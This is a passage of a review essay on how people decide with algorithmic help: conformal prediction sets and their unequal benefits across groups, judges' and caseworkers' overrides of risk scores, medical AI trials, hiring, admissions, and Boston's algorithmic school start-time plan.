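With lenient sets, people sometimes gave the right label when the set lacked it. But these correct answers were fewer than the wrong answers they gave when the set contained the right label, and strict sets led to higher accuracy at every competitive level of coverage. The participants were online workers labelling everyday objects, and specialists might be better at recognising when a set lacks the right label. The researchers call for tests with specialists such as doctors.

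Strict sets can harm some people even when they improve average accuracy. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* argues that an AI should add what a person misses without degrading what the person already knows. A strict set can fail this test by removing a correct answer that the person would have chosen. If doctors had to diagnose from strict sets, more patients might get the right diagnosis, but some would get a wrong one that their doctor would have avoided without the software. Those patients would have a reasonable complaint even if average accuracy improved.

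*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites an experiment in which people were more accurate when shown a set of possible labels than when shown a single label, although large sets may have confused them or slowed them down.

### Sets that help some groups more than others

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, asked whether sets help people make equally good decisions about everyone. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then ran randomised trials on three tasks:

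- Identifying a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, with 20 possible answers. The researchers compared age groups.
- Identifying a person's occupation from a short biography, with ten possible answers. They compared men and women.
- Identifying the emotion in an actor's voice, with eight possible answers. They again compared men and women.

Each task had 200 participants, divided equally among four conditions. One condition offered no sets, and the other three used sets built in different ways, all designed for about 90% coverage. After 20 practice questions, each participant answered 50 more, giving 30,000 answers in total across the tasks. Participants could pick a label outside the set. The groups were the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, who correspond to the people affected by a real decision.

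Cresswell and colleagues define the gain for group a under method t as

δ(t, a) = accuracy with sets − accuracy without sets

The disparate impact of the method is then the largest difference in gain between any two groups:

Δ(t) = max over a and b of [δ(t, a) − δ(t, b)]

If sets raise accuracy from 60% to 70% for one group and from 50% to 52% for another, the disparate impact is 8 points, the difference between gains of 10 points and 2 points. Accuracy rises for both groups, but the gap between them grows from 10 points to 18.

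One method used a single threshold for everybody. Another used a separate threshold for each group to give all groups the same coverage, which many researchers had regarded as the fair solution. The next table shows how each method changed the odds of a correct answer, compared with having no set. Cresswell and colleagues used odds in their main analysis, which adjusted for repeated answers from the same person and for differences in difficulty.

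| Task | Group | One threshold | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Younger | +34% | +37% |
| | Middle | +20% | +19% |
| | Older | +8% | −9% |
| | Age unknown | +6% | −9% |
| Biographies | Women | +46% | +91% |
| | Men | +63% | +44% |
| Voices | Women | +34% | +43% |
| | Men | +36% | +12% |

With one threshold, sets helped every group, though by different amounts in the first two tasks. Equalising the coverage made the differences larger in all three tasks. In the photograph task, people seemed to do slightly worse with sets than without them when judging the older group and the group of unknown age, although these decreases were not statistically significant. In the biography task, equalising the coverage changed which group gained more, from men to women.

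This happens because the classifier is less accurate for some groups than for others. In the photograph task, its accuracy differed by 22 percentage points between age groups. A single threshold therefore leaves out the right answer more often for the harder groups. To raise their coverage to 90%, the software has to add labels to their sets, while it can remove some from the sets for easier groups. Longer sets help people less, so people get less help when judging the harder groups.

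The measurements fit this account fairly well. Each cell below gives the largest difference between groups, first with one threshold and then with equal coverage. The last column compares the odds ratios of the groups that benefited most and least.

| Task | Coverage (percentage points) | Average set size (labels) | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4 → 2.6 | 0.75 → 3.16 | 26% → 51% |
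| Biographies | 2.7 → 0.0 | 0.03 → 0.43 | 12% → 33% |
| Voices | 3.9 → 0.6 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1% → 28% |

Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend giving groups sets of equal average size, but set size can't fully explain the unequal gains. They also tested a method designed to minimise errors while fixing the average number of labels across all cases. In the biography task, its sets for men and women differed by only 0.01 labels on average, yet the odds of a correct answer rose by 91% for women and 42% for men. The share of a group's sets that contain just one label may also matter, since groups with more of these sets tended to gain more.

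In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the recommendation more widely, using language models in place of human participants. They compared five ways of building sets on the same three tasks and a new one, predicting people's income brackets. In all four tasks, benefits tended to be more equal under methods with more equal set sizes and less equal under methods with more equal coverage. One of the better methods sorts the labels into clusters of similar difficulty and gives each cluster its own threshold. It reduced differences in set size without treating demographic groups separately.

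Language models are only a rough substitute for people. Equal coverage was less fair in all three of the original tasks with language models, as it was with people, but the size of the effect often differed. In the biography task, the difference in benefit rose from 6.9% to 8.1% with language models, compared with 12% to 33% with people. In the voice task, it rose from 11% to 79% with language models, compared with 1% to 28% with people. Liu and colleagues propose using the models to decide which methods to test with human participants, which seems sensible.

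Equal set sizes could also be a poor remedy when people must choose from the set. Keeping sets short for a group that is harder to classify means leaving out the right answer more often. Participants in these trials could choose a label outside the set, but under a strict rule they would have got all of those cases wrong. With one threshold, coverage in the photograph task differed by 11.4 percentage points between age groups, so under a strict rule the right answer would have been unavailable that much more often for one group than for another. A designer who wants the higher accuracy of strict sets may therefore have to give up some of the fairness that equal set sizes seem to offer.

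### Lists for doctors

None of these participants had professional responsibility for anyone, so the experiments don't show how doctors would use such lists. Some medical research evaluates the lists themselves. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients talked to a chatbot before seeing their doctor, and the researchers rated lists of possible diagnoses from the AI and from humans. A language model first rewrote the lists in a common style so that the wording wouldn't reveal which came from the AI. These ratings can show whether a list is good, but not whether a doctor who sees it makes a better diagnosis.

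*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts gave them. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too. A doctor might waste time on the unlikely classes or stop taking the sets seriously, and a coverage figure would not reveal either problem.

A more direct test would compare doctors working with and without the sets. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) proposes randomised trials of this kind, measuring the accuracy and speed of practising radiologists. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) suggests that conformal methods have had less practical impact than their technical progress might imply, partly because people usually want to know what to do and rarely want a prediction for its own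 sake.

### Choices without a right answer

Hullman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor who examines a photograph of a patient's skin. Psoriasis may be the most likely diagnosis, but missing a melanoma would be much worse than sending a patient with psoriasis to a specialist. The doctor may therefore be right to act as if the patient had melanoma, even though that diagnosis is probably wrong. Researchers who counted only correct diagnoses would score this decision as a mistake.

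Another limitation of conformal sets is that the usual theory assumes the right answer is fixed regardless of what anyone does, as *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) points out. A photograph shows a dog whichever label a person picks, but a patient's survival can depend on the treatment, and nobody sees what would have happened under the alternatives. The paper develops a method for such cases that builds sets of possible outcomes and uses them to select an action.

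That could help the drug planner with uncertain survival rates, but not with deciding how many lives a smaller gap is worth. Engineers have no agreed examples of correct trade-offs on which to calibrate a set. They could use past planners' choices, but 90% coverage would then mean that the set usually contained what those planners would have picked, including any unfair choices.

The wildfire method has the same problem because it needs a single score for every option. In the game, the AI and the players shared the goal of saving as many tiles as possible. For the drug planner, the designers would first have to choose a score. The table below rescales the planner's four options twice, once by lives saved and once by the size of the gap, and applies ε = 0.5 each time.

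| Score | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Options offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives saved | 1 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Smaller gap | 0 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1 | 3 and 4 |

The two shortlists have no option in common. Each leaves the planner a choice, but the designers have already made the more important choice by choosing the score. They would also have to decide which planners had chosen well before they could search for the best value of ε, as Straitouri and colleagues did.

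## What a human final say does to algorithmic recommendations

Most of the high-stakes systems that researchers have studied give a judge, doctor or caseworker a single recommendation or score rather than a list of options. Studies of these systems are the largest body of evidence on human oversight, but they are only indirect evidence about choosing from a set of options, because a judge who rejects a recommendation to detain someone has no second computed option to consider. The studies do show whether people notice a machine's mistakes and consider factors its designers left out, and anyone choosing from a set of options needs to do both.

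An algorithm can predict better than a judge and still fail to improve the judge's decisions, for instance because the judge ignores it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts, therefore separates studies that compare judges with algorithms from studies of judges who use them. Suppose a judge alone makes 30 mistakes in 100 cases, an algorithm alone makes 20, and the judge with the algorithm makes 25. This arrangement can be defended because it produces five fewer mistakes than the judge alone, and criticized because it produces five more than the algorithm alone. Few studies measure all three error rates.

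### Green's case against human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, official guidelines and similar documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions. Others require officials to keep their discretion, or require their oversight to be "meaningful", which usually means that they can overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

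Green argues that people can't do what these rules expect of them. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve" each time. Officials with real discretion often override the algorithm in the wrong cases. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it's wrong, and automation bias persists after training. Scores also draw attention to what they measure. In simulated cases, judges, law students and lay people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight.

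Green also argues that promising human oversight makes bad tools look safe. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can't improve sentences if it never changes them. Some official guidance doesn't count a person who nearly always agrees with the algorithm as a safeguard, so overseers have to disagree regularly. Green replies that if an algorithm needs that much correction, the agency should fix it or stop using it.

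In an online experiment by Sele and Chugunova, 292 people made predictions and could take advice from an algorithm or from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust the advice than when they had to accept it unchanged. Yet they were less likely to adjust the algorithm's recommendations when these were least accurate, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) also note in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* Human monitoring also made the algorithm's results less accurate.

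Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. This seems sensible even if people oversee algorithms better than Green thinks. But Green's broader claim, that overrides generally do harm, relies heavily on laboratory tasks, many done by people with no relevant training. The evidence from workplaces is more mixed.

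### Judges who ignore the default

Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. The default for people with low or moderate scores became release without bail, though judges could overrule it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that the release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default, but it rose by 4. The median judge overruled the default about two thirds of the time.

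The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail initially rose by 13 points, but more than half of this gain had disappeared by early 2016. The total release rate presumably rose by less, because some of these people would otherwise have paid their bail. These figures compare judges' decisions before and after the reform, or compare their decisions with perfect compliance. They show how little the scores changed those decisions, but not whether the judges were right to resist the scores.

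Recommendations can still influence judges in close cases. Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithmic recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common, probably because judges can point to the recommendation if a released person commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) build a similar idea into a formal model, in which a recommendation acts as a default and departing from it carries a penalty. A judge may therefore follow a recommendation without finding it convincing. A list of options with none highlighted would give judges less protection from blame, because the software would not have favoured any of them.

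According to Lee and colleagues, Albright also found that Kentucky judges overrode the default to impose harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

Virginia gave judges risk scores for use in sentencing, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, find that the scores influenced judges' decisions but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. One reason is that judges were often lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more.

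That leniency counts as a mistake only if preventing crime is the sole aim of sentencing. Many people believe that a 19-year-old deserves more mercy than a 40-year-old who committed the same crime, and the risk score cannot represent this belief. The judges may have predicted the risk well and decided that something else mattered more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a pattern that is harder to defend, in which Black defendants received longer sentences than the algorithm's advice would imply.

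Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the tool. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges were in fact imprisoning those who seemed more dangerous in person, reoffending would have risen more than the simulation estimated.

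### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses a person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no payment. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random.

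| | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge with PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both favoured a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and PSA both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the PSA favoured cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge favoured cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from about 70% to 75.5%. But the judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, so the assessment may have had more effect on who had to pay bail than on how many people did.

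It is hard to tell whether the PSA made the decisions more accurate, because when the judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Randomly assigning cases to be decided with or without the PSA gets around much of this problem. Suppose 25 people in every 100 would commit a crime on a signature bond. The judge alone gives such bonds to 15 of them, and the judge with the PSA gives them to 12. Researchers would see 15 crimes in one group and 12 in the other. Since random assignment makes the groups equally risky on average, they could conclude, without knowing the figure of 25, that the judge with the PSA had correctly identified three more of these people.

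The trial found no significant difference in how often the judge made mistakes with and without the PSA. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, though there were tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also compare the judge with the PSA alone. The PSA never decided a case by itself, so they could calculate only a range for its error rate. Even so, it clearly did worse than the judge in some comparisons, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

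### The judges who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. All the judges saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. They overrode about 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain. The paper compares the results of these decisions with what the algorithm would have achieved alone, but it has no results for judges working without the algorithm.

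Their method holds the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, it compares those people with the 80 whom the algorithm rates as least risky. If 14 of the judge's 80 miss court or get arrested again, compared with 12 of the algorithm's, the judge has picked less accurately. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but prefers to detain more people would not do worse than the algorithm in this comparison.

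Some of the algorithm's 80 would be people the judge detained, so researchers can't observe how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimate this from other judges' decisions. The city assigns cases almost at random, and lenient judges release many of the people whom strict judges would detain.

By this measure, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had rejected recommendations at random.

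An algorithm beat most judges in one city, but another lost to the judge in Dane County. The two studies differed in their tools, their judges and how they compared them. In the Dane County trial, the PSA formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of all cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted unnecessary cash bail as a mistake, so the formula was penalised for being harsher. With a more lenient cut-off, it would have made fewer of these mistakes but missed more people who went on to commit crimes. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in leniency by holding the release rate fixed.

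A judge can therefore be right about how much risk to accept and still be worse than an algorithm at telling who is risky. This suggests letting people choose the release rate and having the algorithm rank the defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% or incarceration by up to 41.9%, compared with judges working alone. A court would have a range of bail policies to choose from, including either of these improvements or something in between. But applying the chosen policy automatically would also have overruled the 10% of judges who knew better than the algorithm.

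Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they find little sign that judges follow the scores blindly. Green's worry that officials approve every recommendation seems not to apply to American judges, but there is more support for Green's other worry, that officials reject the wrong ones.

### Child welfare workers

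In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls about suspected abuse or neglect use a software-generated risk score to help decide which families the county should investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. The study is one of the best pieces of evidence that professionals can catch a machine's mistakes, but it compares workers who saw correct scores with workers who saw wrong ones, so it doesn't measure how they would have done without a score.

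Cheng and colleagues later compared the workers' decisions with what the software alone would have decided. Lee and colleagues report that the gap between the shares of Black and white children the county would investigate was 20% under the software alone and 9% with the workers. The workers used what they knew about the whole case instead of applying the score mechanically.

A smaller gap is an improvement only if the decisions that narrowed it were good. Workers could have narrowed it by sparing Black families needless investigations or by leaving some Black children in danger, and it is impossible to tell which from the size of the gap alone. Similarly, the drug planner could close the gap between groups by letting more people in group A die.

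Child welfare workers also differ from bail judges in what they know. A worker who has just taken a call may have heard that the child's grandmother moved in last week. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, and the hearings lasted less than five minutes.

### Pooled results and evidence from medicine

The broadest summary of older experiments is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. This shortfall appeared mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, and combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone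 were better than the AI, but human involvement tended to worsen results when the AI alone was better.

Those experiments used AI systems far weaker than today's. If the pattern has held, giving humans the final say should reduce accuracy more as the systems improve, at least for decisions that have a right answer.

Angelova and colleagues summarise older studies of doctors, which have mixed results. Most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit. These studies compare doctors' choices with written rules, not with AI. In another study, an algorithm's predictions did not make radiologists right more often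 on average unless they also received information about the patient's circumstances.

The comparison is less favorable to doctors when the algorithm is a language model. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The typical diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access to it gained little of its advantage.

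A follow-up trial, published in 2025, asked 92 doctors how they would manage a patient's care, which often involves several defensible choices. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by about 6.5 points, to roughly the level of GPT-4 alone. The difference between the trials' results may come from the task or from the doctors' greater familiarity with chatbots. Doctors with GPT-4 did not do better than GPT-4 alone in either trial.

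A study of clinics in Kenya is closer to everyday practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without a language model that checked their work, over 39,849 patient visits. The model ran in the background and alerted clinicians to possible problems, and they could ignore the alerts. Clinicians with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The model checked the clinicians' decisions, which reverses the usual arrangement. The study had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the clinicians added anything to the model's judgement.

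All three medical studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken. The gains for doctors and the gap between doctors and AI working alone may both have grown. But the trials by Goh and colleagues used written cases, in which someone had already examined the patient and noted what mattered, work that a doctor in a clinic also has to do.

### Hiring and lending

In hiring and lending, discrimination is often a bigger concern than accuracy, and people usually hope that a human will stop an algorithm from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this by having 1,400 professionals from Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair. The professionals followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair AI, their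 choices were less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still had some influence. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

This result is less surprising than it may sound, because a reviewer might find each rejection of a woman reasonable and never learn that the AI rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men. A set of options that showed the gap between men and women under each possible policy would at least reveal the pattern, provided the designers had measured the right gap.

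Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, seem to have done better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an AI suggested 100 candidates from the company's database. Recruiters could look through the list or skip it, and either way they could search for other candidates themselves. This is one of the few working systems in these studies that let people choose options the algorithm didn't suggest.

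Kaya and Bogers divide the selection rate for women by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 would mean that women and men had the same chance of being selected.

| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Top AI suggestions, with no human involved | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |
| – chosen from the list itself | 0.791 |
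| – found in their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

The recruiters improved on the AI's list when they chose from it, but only the candidates they found elsewhere raised the ratio above that of recruiters working alone. If Jobindex had forbidden outside searches, the combination of recruiters and AI might have lost its advantage. In the image-labelling experiments, by contrast, the freedom to choose outside the set reduced accuracy.

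The comparison has weaknesses. Recruiters chose when to look at the list, partly according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the two groups of jobs may have differed from the start. The ratio in the table also compares all women with all men in the database, whatever their qualifications. If more of the jobs were in construction than in nursing, men would have a higher rate even if nobody discriminated. Jobindex doesn't know who was hired, so the study can't show whether more equal lists led to more equal hiring. The recruiters also couldn't see names or photographs, which may have helped them as much as anything they learned from the AI.

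### College admissions

Lee and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at a selective American university, which had started giving its admissions officers an algorithmic score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. They trained two versions of the algorithm on slightly different past data, and the two were about equally accurate. The versions gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one version, chosen at random.

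When the versions disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by a statistically insignificant 0.42 percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that arbitrary differences between models had little effect on the officers' decisions. That would be good for applicants, who shouldn't lose a university place because an engineer included an extra year of data.

The finding is a little less reassuring than it looks. Only around 4% of these applicants got in, and the margin of error allows for an increase of up to about 1.1 percentage points, so a higher score could have improved an applicant's chances by about a quarter without the experiment reliably detecting it. Officers who never looked at the scores would also have produced the same result as officers who weighed them wisely. The experiment doesn't show whether either score helped, because it compares officers who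 saw one score with officers who saw another.

### Warning people about the algorithm's bias

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning about bias would help people make fairer decisions. They asked 48 lay people to grant or deny parole to people from real American crime records, with some details altered so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history. Each participant made decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation accompanied by a chart of how biased the AI was. The researchers invented both the charts and the recommendations, which were right exactly half the time, no better than chance.

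Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. But the gap in their accuracy between Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points when they decided alone to 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. Daish and colleagues say the charts made people fairer.

Chance is a simpler explanation. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. The 8 decisions made alone covered only four candidates of each race, so a fair person could easily get three right in one group and one right in the other, a gap of 50 points. Gaps due to chance tend to shrink as the number of decisions grows. The last column below shows the average gap to expect from someone who is right 60% of the time regardless of race.

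| Condition | Decisions | Measured racial gap | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| With AI | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| With AI and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues write that a simulation before the experiment found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. This calculation suggests otherwise, since luck alone would produce nearly the same decline. The charts may still have made parole denials more accurate. Among candidates denied parole, the share who had reoffended rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 63% with the charts. But participants found the version with charts harder to use, and the experiment is weak evidence that telling people about an algorithm's bias makes their decisions fairer.

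### When overrides help

People who improve on an algorithm usually have information that it lacks, but extra information isn't enough. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, successful and unsuccessful judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information outside the algorithm's data. The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became harsher with low-risk defendants after another defendant released before trial was arrested for a serious violent crime.

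In a survey, these judges rated race and other demographic factors as far more important than the successful judges did. The successful judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. They were no more experienced than their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Time and attention probably matter too. At Jobindex, the ratio of women to men rose at each stage that required more thought. Among recruiters who used the AI's list, it was 0.734 for the candidates they saw, 0.783 for those whose details they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted. But a better algorithm can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI of different quality and found that those with the weaker AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The effect came mainly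 from experienced recruiters, who may have stopped concentrating when the AI seemed good enough to trust.

People also need to find out when they were wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a 2018 experiment in which lay people who were told after each answer whether they had been right predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. In later experiments without this feedback, people did considerably worse. Judges get slow, lopsided feedback. They may read in the newspaper about a crime committed by someone they released, but they never find out that someone they detained would have behaved. A judge who learns only from mistaken releases will tend to become too strict.

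A person who reviews individual cases is a reasonable safeguard against errors that are visible in a single case. The fault in Allegheny County was this kind of error, because it produced scores that clashed with what workers could read in a family's file or hear on the phone. The discrimination in the Joint Research Centre's experiment and the simulation error that misled the lung committee were not visible in any single case. Only someone with data on many cases could find them.

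Finally, people must be able to override a recommendation without putting themselves at risk, and giving them the final say doesn't remove the pressures on them. The workers in Allegheny County overrode recommendations even when they needed a supervisor's approval, but Albright's findings suggest that judges follow lenient recommendations partly to protect themselves. Concern for their reputation can also discourage judges from following recommendations. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of risk scores, which can misrepresent a defendant's risk and so damage the standing of a judge who relies on them.

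Angelova and colleagues suggest giving skilled judges more freedom than unskilled ones. A court could identify the skilled judges by their results, because the law in that city gives bail judges one measurable aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. The method would be much harder to use for sentencing, where judges may also consider punishment and deterrence. For example, a judge who gives a 19-year-old a lenient sentence might look unskilled if measured only by the reoffending rate, even if the sentence was wise for other reasons.

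## School timetables and radiotherapy plans chosen from computed options

Unlike most judges and caseworkers, some school officials who set start times and some doctors who plan radiotherapy work with a range of computed trade-offs.

### Boston's trade-off between buses and start times

Start times affect a district's costs because one bus can serve several schools. Suppose three schools each need ten buses. If they start an hour apart, the same ten buses may be able to serve all three, but if they all start at 8:30, the district needs 30. Boston had spread its schools over three start times, 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, since 1990. Schools were supposed to rotate through these times every five years, but the district never enforced the rule.

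*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that by 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although American paediatricians recommend that teenagers start no earlier than 8:30. A third of elementary students finished after 4:00. Elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later, and poorer high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

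The three researchers, then at MIT, first wrote software to plan bus routes. It found a way to run the existing timetable with 530 buses instead of 650. The district removed 50 buses in the first year and saved about $5 million, without making the average ride longer. When the researchers let the software change start times too, they found a timetable that needed 450 buses.

In autumn 2016, the district asked parents and staff to rate every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 as a school start time, on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that their favourite time counted as 1 and their least favourite as 0. For example, if a parent's ratings ran from 2 to 6 and 9:00 got a 5, 9:00 would count as 0.75. They then averaged the results into a preference score for each timetable, with parents counting twice as much as staff.

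Rescaling hides how strongly people feel. A parent who would find a 7:30 start mildly annoying can count the same as one who would lose a job over it. Response rates were also lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. Because replies were sparse, the researchers added three imaginary parents with average citywide preferences to every school. If only three parents at a school replied, half of the parents' score for that school came from the citywide average.

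The most popular times were between 8:00 and 8:30, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Bertsimas and colleagues plotted the preference score against the number of buses to show the cost of meeting people's preferences. Each extra point on the score could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. The district had never been able to see or measure such a trade-off before.

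Parents also disagreed with each other, even within a single school, so any start time would have had fierce critics. District officials therefore turned from the preference score to broader aims from their consultations. They wanted high schools to start later, elementary schools to finish earlier, and schools with many special-education students to get better times. They also wanted to spend the savings on classrooms and distribute the good start times fairly.

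### What the software computed and what officials chose

The researchers combined these aims in a weighted sum, and the district set the weights. The software searched for timetables that did well under given weights, and the team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. In December 2017, the Boston School Committee voted unanimously that future timetables should pursue the agreed aims. The district chose a scenario that the researchers' chart labels "Optimal", although it was optimal only for the weights used to produce it.

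The new timetable for the district's 125 schools was a large improvement on the measures the district had chosen. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The district expected to have up to $18 million more for classrooms. Ellen Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that around 54% of students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old timetable, that slot was the most common one only for white students, 39% of whom had it.

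But the plan would have changed the start times of 84% of schools, in some cases from 9:30 to 7:15. Children as young as four would have started that early, according to the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents students*. Some families faced three different bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and about 80 testified against the plan at a meeting where parents held signs reading "Families over algorithms". The Dorchester Reporter's *BPS Parent* quotes one parent's complaint that "you can't ask us what we want, then do what you want". The district dropped the plan on 22 December, about two weeks after the committee's vote.

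Blaming the algorithm was mostly unfair, because people decided that teenagers' sleep and a fairer distribution justified such large changes. The researchers' model could also penalise any move away from a school's current time, so officials could have asked for less disruption. Joi Ito, in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, adds that further constraints could have prevented extreme results, such as schools finishing at 1:30. Ito had co-signed a newspaper article that criticised the plan and blamed the city's political process for it, but he came to think that the timetable would have been much better for most people. Goodman points out that putting more weight on stability would have made the timetable less equitable.

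The committee voted on the schedule's aims, but parents were reacting to the start times. Someone could support later high school starts without realising that their own child's elementary school would move to 7:15. The district's consultations had reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings, but according to Goodman they hadn't explained how individual families' schedules would change, and families had no chance to try the model. The *Boston Globe* later published a simulation that let readers adjust the priorities, which would have been more useful before the vote.

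Most of the protesters seem to have been white and from wealthier areas, although white families made up only about 15% of those in the school system. But the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan, because poorer households have less flexibility to adjust to new hours. Too few people at some schools answered the researchers' survey to show whether parents' income affected which times suited their younger children. Giving each racial group an equal share of starts between 8:00 and 9:00 is a reasonable measure of equity, but it doesn't account for whether those times fit parents' work shifts.

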